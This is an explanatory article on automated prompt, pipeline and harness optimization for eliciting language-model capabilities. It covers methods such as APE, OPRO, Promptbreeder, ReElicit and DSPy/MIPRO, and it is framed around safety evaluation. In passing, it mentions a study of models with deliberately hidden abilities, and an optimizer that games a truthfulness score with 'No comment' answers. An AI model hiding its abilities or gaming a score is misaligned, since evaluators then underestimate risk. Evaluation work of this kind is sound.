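# Automated Prompt and Pipeline Optimization for Eliciting Model Capabilities

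## What is automated elicitation, and why automate it?

How well a large language model does a task depends partly on the instruction, any worked examples and, in larger systems, the code that selects the model's next input. Two people who test the same model on the same questions can therefore get different scores. *Capability elicitation* is the effort to get a trained model to perform a task as well as it can. In automated elicitation, a program does much of this work by trying many versions of the prompt or surrounding code, scoring the model's answers under each, and keeping the versions that score best. The search never changes the weights (the numbers set by training) of the model under test, called the *target model*.

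Developers use these methods to improve products. Safety evaluators use them because they need to know before release whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack, and a low score from a poorly written prompt would falsely reassure them.

### Why one prompt gives only a lower bound

BERT, an early language model from Google, fills in blanks. Given "DirectX is developed by" and a blank, it ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. When "developed" was changed to "created", it ranked Microsoft first. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports this example. The researchers collected alternative wordings by taking them from Wikipedia sentences and by translating prompts into German and back. They picked the best wording for each type of fact on one set of facts and tested it on another. Accuracy rose from 31.1% with the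 original hand-written prompts to 34.1% for the smaller version of BERT, and from 32.3% to 39.4% for the larger one. Combining the answers from several prompts raised the smaller version's accuracy to 39.6%.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. The same reasoning applies to skills. A model's *latent ability* is what it could do under some suitable input or setup, whether or not a given test shows it. Success under one prompt shows that the ability exists, but failure does not show that it is absent, because another prompt might bring it out. A model's *headroom* on a task is the part of its shortfall that a better prompt could remove, which cannot be determined from a single score.

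The argument assumes that the model retrieved its correct answers, but it could have guessed them. In the same benchmark, always guessing the most common answer for each type of fact scores 22.0%, because a few answers dominate some types (more than half the answers about native languages are "French"). A prompt that nudged the model towards common answers would therefore raise the score without retrieving any facts. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter average that gives each distinct answer equal weight, on which the same guessing strategy scores 2.2%.

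Luck matters even more when an evaluator counts a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded test questions and found that models got substantially more questions right under at least one wording than under the original. Some of that gap reflects latent knowledge. But a model guessing at random on four-option questions would have about a 94% chance of getting each question right at least once in ten rewordings, so the share of questions solved under any wording is better used as an upper bound on what the model knows than as an estimate of it.

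Safety testers need to know whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt to elicit one doesn't show that it does. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, points out that prompting techniques keep improving, which makes it hard to tell whether a negative result is meaningful or whether a better technique would change it. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, reports that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

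*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques for improving a trained model by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. The paper reports no new experiments. Its survey covers tools, agent code and fine-tuning as well as prompts, so the figures describe elicitation in the broad sense. The gain from prompt wording alone could be much smaller.

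### What the search can change

Suppose the task is to solve a set of school chemistry problems. The simplest thing to optimize is the *instruction*, the text that describes the task, such as "Solve the problem and give the answer with its unit." An optimizer can also choose which *demonstrations*, or worked examples, to include in the prompt, how many to show, and in what order.

A *pipeline* is a program that makes several model calls in a set order, each with its own prompt. One call might restate the problem, a second calculate, and a third check the units. Changing the first prompt changes what the second call receives, so the prompts interact. *BayesFlow* (2026) describes DSPy, a widely used framework for programming pipelines, as separating a program's logic from the wording of its prompts. This lets an optimizer rewrite the prompts without changing the program's structure.

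The widest target is the *harness*. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions and reading their results, and its harness is everything except the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the harness as code that wraps the model and controls each call to it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists its parts, including the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the control flow, automatic output checks, and settings such as token limits. Until recently, people wrote all of this by hand. Newer methods such as Meta-Harness search over the harness code itself, though *Harness-Zero* (2026) notes that the best harness differs between domains and models.

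Widening the target of the search makes it less clear whose ability the score measures. If the search adds a calculator to the chemistry harness, the new score measures the model and the calculator together. If it adds five attempts per problem and a vote among them, part of the gain comes from *test-time scaling*, or raising the score by using more computation on each item. An evaluator estimating what a criminal with ordinary software could achieve may accept both kinds of gain, but someone comparing two models would want to hold tools and computation equal.

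Access also limits what a method can change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator sends text and reads the output, from white-box access, which includes the weights and gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the result changes with a small change in each input number. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include, for example, the probability of each word the model might produce. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access to closed models, which rules out every method that needs gradients, including *soft prompts*, short sequences of input vectors that gradient descent trains while the weights stay fixed.

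### The common problem, and one round of the loop

Nearly all the methods attack the same problem. Let $M$ be the target model and $P$ the set of allowed *candidates*, where a candidate is one version of the prompt, pipeline or harness. Let $S$ be the *search set*, meaning all the task items that influence the search, each with an input $x$ and a right answer $y$. A scoring function $s$ returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, or something finer. The optimizer looks for

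$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}s\big(M(p,x),\,y\big)$$

which is the candidate with the highest average score. The evaluator then computes the same average for $p^{*}$ on a *test set*, whose items played no part in the search, and reports that number.

*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou et al., 2025) gives the objective in almost this form and adds that nobody can solve it exactly, because the space of possible texts is too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^235 different prompts of 50 tokens. The methods therefore search by proposing some candidates, running and scoring them, selecting the best, and repeating.

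In an invented example of one round, an evaluator splits 300 chemistry problems at random into three sets of 100. The optimizer may read the questions, answers and failures in the *training set*, and it uses the *validation set* to choose among candidates. Together, these two sets are the *search set*. The evaluator keeps the remaining 100 problems, the *test set*, out of the search.

The search starts from a *seed prompt*, "Solve the problem." The optimizer runs the target model with this prompt on the training set, at a cost of 100 *rollouts* (a rollout is one run on one item). The model gets 58 right. A second language model, the *proposer*, reads the 42 failures and sees that many come from skipped unit conversions and that others give the right number with no unit. It writes four new instructions. The proposer may be the same model as the target, and in some methods it sees only the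 scores of earlier candidates and none of the failures. The optimizer then runs the seed prompt and the four new candidates on the validation set, another 500 rollouts:

| Instruction | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem. (seed) | 61 |
| Think carefully and solve the problem. | 60 |
| Solve the problem. Reply with a number and its unit. | 64 |
| Convert all quantities to moles, then solve. | 66 |
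| Write the balanced equation, convert to moles, solve, and give the unit. | 71 |

In the selection step, the optimizer keeps the last instruction and starts the next round from it. Other optimizers keep several candidates so one lucky score does not determine the whole search.

After ten rounds like this, the optimizer has used about 5,100 rollouts, and its best instruction scores 74 on the validation set, 13 points above the seed. The evaluator then runs both prompts on the test set for the first time. The seed scores 60 and the optimized instruction 68, so the *held-out gain*, the gain on items that played no part in the search, is 8 points. The other 5 points are *overstatement*. The search tried about forty instructions and kept the one that did best on the 100 validation problems, so some of its lead was luck. The 8-point gain is also uncertain, because a score near 65% on 100 questions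 has a standard error of almost 5 points.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar discipline to outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and seven other governments. The paper suggests an exploratory set of two to five items for first experiments by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set of 20–30% that nobody looks at during tuning. Its tuning set corresponds to the example's training and validation sets combined. It treats the percentages as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of items matters more, and it lists tuning on the data used for the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

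### What people do by hand

Manual elicitation follows the same loop with a person as the proposer. The evaluator runs the model on a few items, reads the transcripts, guesses what went wrong, and makes a change, such as clarifying the instructions, changing the answer format, adding a tool, or asking the model to break the task into steps. Then the evaluator runs the model again. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, describe hand prompting as relying on intuition and repeated trial and error. Two people may end up with different prompts because they read different transcripts, try different fixes, and stop when they run out of time or the score looks good enough. If they record only the final prompt, a reader cannot tell how many attempts it took.

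The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had this problem across its own teams. Its July 2025 publication *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt that helped last year's model on cyber tasks may not help this year's model on the same tasks, or last year's model on biology questions, so teams found it hard to build on what they had learned.

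The protocol is a checklist that starts with a baseline, a score under a plain setup, so that researchers can measure any gain. They decide in advance what kind of analysis to run, and they do a pilot study, a small trial that can expose a broken tool or a faulty scorer before the expensive runs begin. They guard against data leakage, which in the chemistry example would mean including a test problem, or a hint drawn from one, in the prompt. They also check whether the items they tune on differ in kind from the items they test on.

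AISI's researchers report their results in a shared format and include the techniques that failed. AISI says it does this to save colleagues from repeating the work. A record of failures also helps outsiders judge a success, because the best of three prompts deserves more trust than one that won by the same margin among three hundred.

The rest of the checklist concerns craft: fixing egregious failures, making sure the model can use its tools, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive of these items as evolving norms and has a working group that maintains them. However, a person trying to exhaust the prompting techniques by hand has no natural stopping point.

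A program can give every model the same number of candidates and rollouts, log each one with its score, and run overnight. Speed helps because outside evaluators often have only days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The International Network now lists both manual iteration and optimization by a language model as ordinary ways to refine prompts.

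Even with automation, someone still has to choose the seed prompt, the scoring rule, the budget and the parts of the system that the search may alter. The search also needs answers that a program can score, so it suits chemistry problems better than tasks like writing a research plan. Automation can make test-set leakage worse, because a person who tunes prompts on the test set may try ten, whereas an optimizer set up with the same mistake will try hundreds and pick whichever fits those items best.

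### From trigger words to prompt-writing models

People wrote the first prompts of this kind by hand. In 2019, OpenAI researchers got GPT-2 to summarize articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. Others rewrote database facts as sentences with a blank for the model to fill in, a practice that Jiang and colleagues set out to improve.

A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to choose the words in a prompt. To classify a film review as positive or negative, it gave the model the review, then a few "trigger" tokens, then a blank. If the model predicted a word such as "marvelous" for the blank, the review was classified as positive. The search begins with placeholders as triggers and improves them one at a time. It computes the gradient of the log-probability of the right label with respect to the trigger's input vector. The dot product of that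 gradient with each vocabulary word's input vector gives a quick estimate of how much the word would help in that position. The search keeps the top *k* words, runs the model with each on a fresh batch of reviews, and retains the best. It returns the prompt from the whole search that scores best on separate development data, and a test set gives the final score.

For RoBERTa, the best triggers were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to write. They raised test accuracy on film reviews from 85.2% with a hand-written prompt to 91.4%. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. On the fact benchmark that Jiang and colleagues had used, AutoPrompt reached 43.3%, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. The film-review comparison somewhat favors the search, because the hand-written prompt was a single template ("this movie was", then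 the blank) with one word for each verdict. The search tuned its verdict words as well as its triggers, in a run that took two days on eight graphics cards. Still, the accuracy gains required no change to the models' weights.

AutoPrompt needs gradients, which took more compute as models grew, and companies increasingly offered their models only through text interfaces that don't provide them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't use gradients. It shows a language model a few input-output pairs, asks what instruction could have produced them, scores each suggestion on the target model, and keeps the best. Across 24 short language tasks, the chosen instructions averaged 0.810, compared with 0.749 for human-written ones (the average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results). The suggested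 instructions were also in ordinary English, so a person could read the best one and form a view of why it worked.

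## How can search by score alone improve an instruction?

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), introduced by Zhou and colleagues, evaluates each candidate instruction by a single number, usually the share of items the target model got right, without examining the model's mistakes. Several later methods work under the same restriction. They are easy to apply because they need neither gradients nor transcripts, but the proposer gets no direct information about why one instruction beat another.

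### Inferring the instruction from examples

APE shows the proposer a few input-output pairs (five in the main experiments) and by default samples 50 guesses at the instruction the pairs follow. More guesses help, with diminishing returns. On six tasks, the best instruction reached human level at 64 samples. Proposals get worse as tasks get harder. Every instruction from the largest InstructGPT model (an OpenAI model of 2022) worked reasonably well when the task was to form plurals, but half were off topic on a harder task.

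Scoring every candidate on every item takes many rollouts, so APE works in stages. Suppose there are 50 candidates and 200 items. Running every candidate on every item takes 10,000 rollouts. Testing all 50 on 20 items, the best ten on another 60, and the best three on the remaining 120 takes only 1,960. However, a good instruction may score poorly by chance on the first 20 items and be dropped.

An optional last step asks the proposer to paraphrase the highest-scoring instructions and then scores the paraphrases. This raised the average quality of the pool, but the best instruction usually stayed the same, and quality levelled off after three rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore left the step out by default.

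With InstructGPT as the target, APE's instructions matched or beat human ones on all 24 short language tasks and on 17 of 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. APE also searched for a replacement for "Let's think step by step", a hand-written phrase that makes models reason before they answer. The best phrase it found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%.

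### Showing the proposer its past scores

APE's paraphrasing step discards most of what the search has learned. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, put the record of past attempts into the proposer's prompt. They called the method OPRO, for "optimization by prompting". With its default settings on GSM8K, it runs as follows:

```
history = the seed instruction and its score
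repeat 200 times:
    top      = the 20 best instructions in history, worst first
    examples = 3 random training questions with their answers
    show the proposer top (with scores) and examples
    ask it 8 times for a new instruction that scores higher
    for each new instruction p:
        score = share of about 260 fixed items the target gets right with p
        add p and its score to history
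return the best-scoring instruction in history
```

In the best-known run, the target was PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model, and the proposer was a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The seed instruction, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the search items. By the sixth step, the search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. At step 107, it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step".

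That 8-point gain is somewhat inflated because the paper reports the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of proposer and target. Results were also weaker on text-bison, a related model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The instructions from four proposers scored between 62.7% and 68.5%, and two of the four scored below APE's phrase, at 65.6%.

The history seems to matter. When the researchers asked for 50 instructions at once, giving the proposer task examples but no past attempts beyond the seed and its score, none beat the seed. The step-by-step search found a better one, "Let's do the math!", after about as many attempts. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* also reports worse results when the proposer was given the ranking without the scores, or the list in a different order. Order may matter because language models tend to imitate what they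 read last, so it helps to put the best instruction at the end.

The proposer also has to be capable enough to use the record. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested OPRO with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and with Gemini-Pro, and concluded that small models are limited as optimizers.

### Breeding prompts

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and produce new ones by *mutation* (altering one prompt) and *crossover* (combining two). Older evolutionary programs swapped words at random, which often ruins a sentence. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model make both kinds of change instead. Given "Classify the review as positive or negative" and "Read the text, then decide how the writer feels", the model might combine them into "Read the review, then classify the writer's feeling as positive or negative".

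EvoPrompt has two versions. The genetic version picks prompt $i$ as a parent with probability $s_i/\sum_j s_j$, where $s_i$ is the prompt's score. This favors good prompts only slightly, since a prompt scoring 70 is 17% more likely to be picked than one scoring 60. Most of the selection pressure comes afterwards, when the method pools $N$ children with the $N$ existing prompts and keeps the $N$ with the highest scores.

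The other version imitates differential evolution, a method for numerical problems that builds a new solution as $y=a+F(b-c)$, adding the scaled difference between two solutions to a third. In the text version, the model finds where two prompts differ and rewrites only those parts, on the assumption that wording shared by two surviving prompts is probably useful. It then works the rewritten parts into the best prompt so far and crosses the result with an existing prompt. The new prompt replaces the existing one if it scores higher. Letting the model rewrite the shared wording too lowered accuracy on one task from 75.6% to 69.9%.

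That task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, also produced the largest gain on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The hand-written prompt scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing, which left plenty of room for improvement. On film reviews, where the hand-written prompt already scored 93.7%, the same version added about one point. On 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 gained an average of 3.5 points over "Let's think step by step", with a gain of 25 points on one task. The 3.5-point average is weak evidence because Guo and colleagues ran that experiment only once and chose prompts using items from the test set.

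*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both the task prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Each member of the population has two task prompts, which the target model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." Given the mutation prompt $M$ followed by a task prompt $P$, the language model writes a new task prompt, $P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P)$. At other times, it is given a fixed higher-level instruction $H$ followed by $M$ and writes a new mutation prompt, $M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M)$. The algorithm scores pairs of members on 100 random training items and replaces the lower scorer with a mutated copy of the higher scorer.

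Promptbreeder has nine mutation operators. One takes a correct solution and generates an instruction that might have produced it, much as APE does. Another shows the model a list of current prompts without their scores, because in early trials the model failed to interpret the scores and copied entries from the list. This conflicts with OPRO's finding that scores help, and neither paper establishes why the results differ.

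On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. But Promptbreeder called the target model twice per question and OPRO only once, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Promptbreeder's best prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". That would have been hard to predict, and the wording doesn't show why it worked.

### What a search costs

The number of calls to the target model is

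$$\text{calls}=\text{candidates}\times\text{items per candidate}\times\text{calls per item}.$$

OPRO generates eight instructions at each of 200 steps, for a total of 1,600 candidates. Promptbreeder ran a population of 50 members for 20 to 30 generations, and the table assumes that it scores each member once per generation. The last row is a 2026 method for small budgets.

| Search | Candidates | Items per candidate | Calls per item | Calls to the target |
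|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO on GSM8K | 1,600 | about 260 | 1 | about 418,000 |
| Promptbreeder | 1,000–1,500 | 100 | 2 | 200,000–300,000 |
| ReElicit | 30 | 250–500 | 1 | 7,500–15,000 |

OPRO also calls the proposer, but only 1,600 times, so nearly all of its calls are for scoring. Scoring each candidate on all 7,473 GSM8K training problems would have taken about 12 million calls, which is why OPRO used only 3.5% of the problems.

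A budget of 5,000 model calls, at one call per item, is enough to score five candidate instructions on 1,000 items each, 50 candidates on 100 items, or 250 candidates on 20. For accuracies near 65%, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5, 5 or 11 points, respectively. Using the same items for every candidate removes some of this noise, because a hard item then counts against all of them. Still, 20 items are too few to reliably detect a 3-point improvement, and five candidates may not include one. The tradeoff is harder for agents, because each task can take many calls. At 40 calls per task, the same budget covers 125 rollouts, or five candidates on 25 tasks each.

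### Searching with thirty evaluations

Sometimes each score is so expensive that the search can afford only a few dozen. A company might have to run a live trial with users to learn how one prompt affects satisfaction, and it gets back a single average. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, designed ReElicit for this setting. It starts from five scored prompts and then repeats these steps five times:

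1. The proposer reads the prompts and their scores and names a few features that might explain the differences, usually two or three. For a sarcasm-detection task, one feature was how explicitly the prompt lists the signs of sarcasm.
2. The proposer rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, this time without seeing the scores. Each prompt is now a point $z$ in a small space.
3. The optimizer fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score $f(z)$ at any point along with its uncertainty. Predictions are more certain near points that already have scores.
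4. The optimizer picks five new points with a rule based on *expected improvement*, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,f(z)-f_{\text{best}})]$. A point can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because it is uncertain enough that it might be.
5. The proposer writes a prompt for each point, rates its own draft, and revises it to bring the ratings closer to the target. The optimizer then scores the five prompts.

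Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Llama 3.3 70B as the proposer. They compared it with simplified versions of APE, OPRO, Promptbreeder and a fourth method, allowing each method 30 evaluations. Across tasks and repeated runs, ReElicit matched or beat another given method 81% of the time on average. Its clearest win was on logical expressions, where it scored 76.8% and the APE-style search scored 71.9%. It tied with Promptbreeder at 83.3% on GSM8K. The APE-style search scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

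These figures are the best scores on the items that guided the search, so they show which method raises the score fastest but not how much of the gain would carry over to a test set. The Gaussian process itself contributed little. When Lin and colleagues replaced its choices with random points in the feature space, the final score fell by only 0.7 points on average.

### Choosing which items to score

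A tight budget can also go to fewer, better-chosen items. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a proposer trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the proposer's weights so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like its higher-scoring ones. The target model stays fixed, and accuracy is the only feedback.

They asked why this works on some tasks and fails on others. Take one item, $N$ candidate prompts, and $M$ attempts at the item with each. Prompt $n$ succeeds with probability $p_n$, and the average of these is $\bar p$. The expected variance of the measured scores is then $V_{\text{luck}}+V_{\text{real}}$, with

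$$V_{\text{luck}}=\frac{N-1}{NM}\,\operatorname{avg}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big],\qquad V_{\text{real}}=\operatorname{avg}\big[(p_n-\bar p)^2\big],$$

where "avg" is the average over the $N$ prompts. The first term comes from luck in the answers and the second from real differences between the prompts.

Only the second term helps the search. More attempts shrink the first term, but adding test problems can shrink the second term too. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Either problem alone clearly separates the prompts, but both prompts average 60% across the pair.

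The p1 method estimates both terms for every small subset of items and keeps the subset on which the prompts really differ most. Training used AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and testing used AIME 2025. The target, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 47.0% before optimization. Training on all 30 problems raised the score to 47.2%, compared with 54.0% for training on two.

The choice of items mattered a lot. Another highly ranked pair gave 50.1%, and training on one particular problem alone lowered the score to 45.0%. With a smaller Qwen3 model, the best pair added only 1.3 points. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise formatting rules, using fewer items lowered the score from 39.5% with all 64 training items to 37.4% with the best 16. Gao and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that a prompt that helps with one formatting rule tends to help with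 others, whereas the best prompt differs from one maths problem to another.

Selecting items also takes compute. The variance estimates in the paper's analysis of AIME used 61,440 rollouts, with each of 16 prompts tried 128 times on each of 30 problems. The winning prompt was an instruction to think aloud and include every step, even dead ends. If that produced longer answers, part of the 7-point gain comes from test-time scaling.

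### What a score leaves out

In the chemistry example, one instruction raised the score from 61 to 64 out of 100. The score doesn't show whether the remaining 36 failures come from missing units, unbalanced equations or arithmetic. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information, while the failed answers run to thousands of words. Optimizers that use written explanations of failures try to recover some of the lost information.

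A search can also raise a score in an unwanted way. Zhou and colleagues ran APE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they rewarded truthfulness alone, APE found instructions that led the model to answer "No comment", which is never false. They then rewarded answers that were both true and informative, and APE found instructions that produced such answers over 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt.

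All these methods also rely on good prompts being worded like other good prompts, which isn't always the case. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". The third prompt is what crossover would produce from the first two, yet it scored lower than both.

ReElicit depends on the same assumption. Lin and colleagues prove that its best prompt falls short of the true optimum by at most $\delta+2BL\eta$, where $\delta$ is the shortfall according to the features, $\eta$ is how far those features are from ideal ones, and $B$ and $L$ limit how sharply the score can change as the features change. If rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can lower the score by 20 points, features that describe meaning won't capture the difference, and the bound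 is too loose to be useful.

PaLM 2-L may be an extreme case, since it had no training in following instructions. Its GSM8K scores ranged from 34.0% with no instruction to 71.8% with the best hand-written one. For text-bison, which had that training, the range was 56.8% to 64.4%. Search is easier when a model's scores vary less with the instruction, but it also has less room to improve them.

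## How are instructions and demonstrations tuned across a pipeline?

The methods described so far tune a single prompt and score its output directly. In a pipeline, the evaluator usually has a right answer only for the last step. For example, one pipeline answers trivia questions from HotPotQA, each of which needs facts from two Wikipedia articles. One model call writes a search query, another reads the results and writes a follow-up query, and a last call reads everything and answers. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the fault is in the first query, the follow-up query or the final reading. Working out how much each prompt contributed to the result is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

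In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tried several ways to tune a pipeline's prompts. One was to change a single prompt at a time and hold the rest fixed. This is slow, and improving one prompt may not help until another is fixed. For example, a better search query gains nothing while the answering prompt still misreads the passages. In early trials this method did no better than the alternatives. Another was to run an OPRO-style search on each prompt, using the whole pipeline's score to judge it, but a good answering prompt then scores badly whenever it is paired with a poor query prompt. They favored fitting a statistical model to past trials to estimate which choices raised the score. This approach builds on DSPy, the framework that keeps a pipeline's code separate from its prompts.

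### How DSPy represents a pipeline

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, wrote the HotPotQA pipeline roughly like this:

```
write_query  = ChainOfThought("context, question -> search_query")
write_answer = ChainOfThought("context, question -> answer")

context = []
repeat twice:
    query    = write_query(context, question)
    context += search(query)            # three passages per search
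answer = write_answer(context, question)
```

Each string with an arrow is a *signature*, which names the inputs and outputs of a step. A *module* determines how the model carries out a signature. `Predict` prompts the model for the output directly, and `ChainOfThought` prompts it to reason first. Every module stores an instruction and a list of demonstrations. At the start, the instruction is generic ("Given the fields 'context', 'question', produce the fields 'answer'") and the list is empty.

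The developer also supplies a scoring function, which DSPy calls the *metric*. It might check whether the program's answer exactly matches the correct one. An optimizer takes the program, the metric and a training set, and returns a copy with better instructions, better demonstrations or both. The same optimizer can work on any pipeline because it only needs to run the program and read the score.

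### Bootstrapping demonstrations

A HotPotQA training item has a question and a final answer. The query-writing module would benefit from examples of good queries, but nobody has written any. DSPy gets them from the pipeline's own successes, a procedure known as *bootstrapping*:

1. A *teacher*, by default a copy of the pipeline itself, runs on a training question. DSPy records the inputs and outputs of every module, which together form a *trace*.
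2. The metric scores the final answer.
3. If the answer passes, DSPy stores each module's input and output as a demonstration for that module. Otherwise it discards the trace.
4. DSPy moves to the next question until it has enough demonstrations, by default up to four per module.

The teacher's prompt may include labelled examples. DSPy's guide to these optimizers, *BootstrapFewShot family*, explains that the software first removes the current question from those examples so the teacher can't copy the answer.

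One HotPotQA question asks for the birth year of the author of a documentary series about the Victorians. In one trace, the model's follow-up query was "Jeremy Paxman birth year". Nobody had labelled that query as good, but DSPy kept it as a demonstration because the pipeline went on to give the right answer.

Khattab and colleagues tested bootstrapping on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with GPT-3.5 and a `ChainOfThought` module. Model-generated demonstrations gave a test accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 72.4% for demonstrations with human-written reasoning. The comparison slightly favors bootstrapping because the optimizer searched for a good set of model-generated demonstrations but drew the human-written ones at random. On HotPotQA, the pipeline above had a test score of 31.2% with randomly drawn question-answer pairs and 39.6% with bootstrapping.

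The most surprising gain came from a GSM8K program that used `Predict`, with no instruction to reason. Without demonstrations, it scored 24.0% on the questions used to guide the search. Bootstrapping raised this to 44.0%, and using the improved program as the teacher for another round raised it to 64.7% (61.7% on the test set). The researchers read the demonstrations and found worked solutions in the answer field. The metric checked only the final number, so traces with reasoning in that field passed and became demonstrations, which led the model to reason there too. Much of the gain therefore came from chain-of-thought reasoning.

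When the target model is its own teacher, it could already produce all the worked steps. Better performance on held-out examples then suggests that the model already had the ability but used it unreliably, which is useful evidence for an evaluator looking for latent ability.

### Searching over sets of demonstrations

Some sets of demonstrations work much better than others. Bootstrap few-shot with random search (BFRS) therefore bootstraps many times, shuffling the training items and varying the number of demonstrations, and keeps the set with the highest validation score. By default, it tries 16 candidates, including three fixed baselines that show whether the random search helped: no demonstrations, labelled examples only, and one bootstrapped set from the unshuffled data.

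Khattab and colleagues typically tested 10–20 candidates on 150–300 validation items, which takes a few thousand pipeline runs. If the user doesn't supply a validation set, DSPy scores candidates on the training set, which is risky because some of those questions may already be in the prompt with their answers.

BFRS treats the demonstrations for all modules as a single set. A candidate with excellent query examples and poor answer examples gets a middling score, and the search cannot combine its query examples with better answer examples from another candidate.

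### MIPROv2

MIPRO, the main method Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced, combines these parts in different ways and also tunes the instructions. The version now in DSPy, MIPROv2, begins by bootstrapping several demonstration sets for each module.

A proposer then writes several instructions for each module. The optimizer grounds these instructions in the task by giving the proposer a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some bootstrapped demonstrations, and a randomly chosen tip, such as "Don't be afraid to be creative!" The data summary also comes from a language model, which reads the training set in batches, notes patterns, and condenses its notes to two or three sentences.

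The last stage searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. Suppose a pipeline has two modules, with ten instructions and ten demonstration sets for each. That makes four choices with ten options each, or $10^4=10{,}000$ configurations. In 30 trials, the search can try only 0.3% of them.

MIPRO chooses what to try with a *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE), a method that engineers developed for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. TPE sorts past trials by score and labels the top fraction $\gamma$ as good. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives 15% as an example. Let $l(x)$ be the estimated frequency of option $x$ among the good trials and $g(x)$ its frequency among the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a trial with $x$ will be good is

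$$P(\text{good}\mid x)=\frac{\gamma\,l(x)}{\gamma\,l(x)+(1-\gamma)\,g(x)}=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,g(x)/l(x)}.$$

This probability is highest where $l(x)/g(x)$ is highest, so the search favors options that are common among good trials and rare among the others. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) notes that within TPE this is equivalent to maximizing expected improvement, the quantity ReElicit bases its choices on.

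Suppose the search has finished 20 trials, so three count as good. The table shows four of the ten instructions for the answering module. To avoid zero frequencies, the calculation adds one imaginary trial to each group and spreads it evenly over the ten instructions. For instruction A, $l=(2+0.1)/(3+1)=0.525$.

| Instruction | Uses in the 3 good trials | Uses in the other 17 | $l$ | $g$ | $l/g$ |
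|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.061 | 8.6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.275 | 0.172 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.228 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 4.5 |

The next trial would probably use A, and the optimizer would make the other three choices in the same way. D ranks above B, although no trial has used it, because the imaginary trial counts for more in the small group of good trials. This gives untried options a fairly high ratio and keeps the search exploring. At the start there are no trials to learn from, so Optuna, the software MIPRO uses for this step, picks the first ten configurations at random by default.

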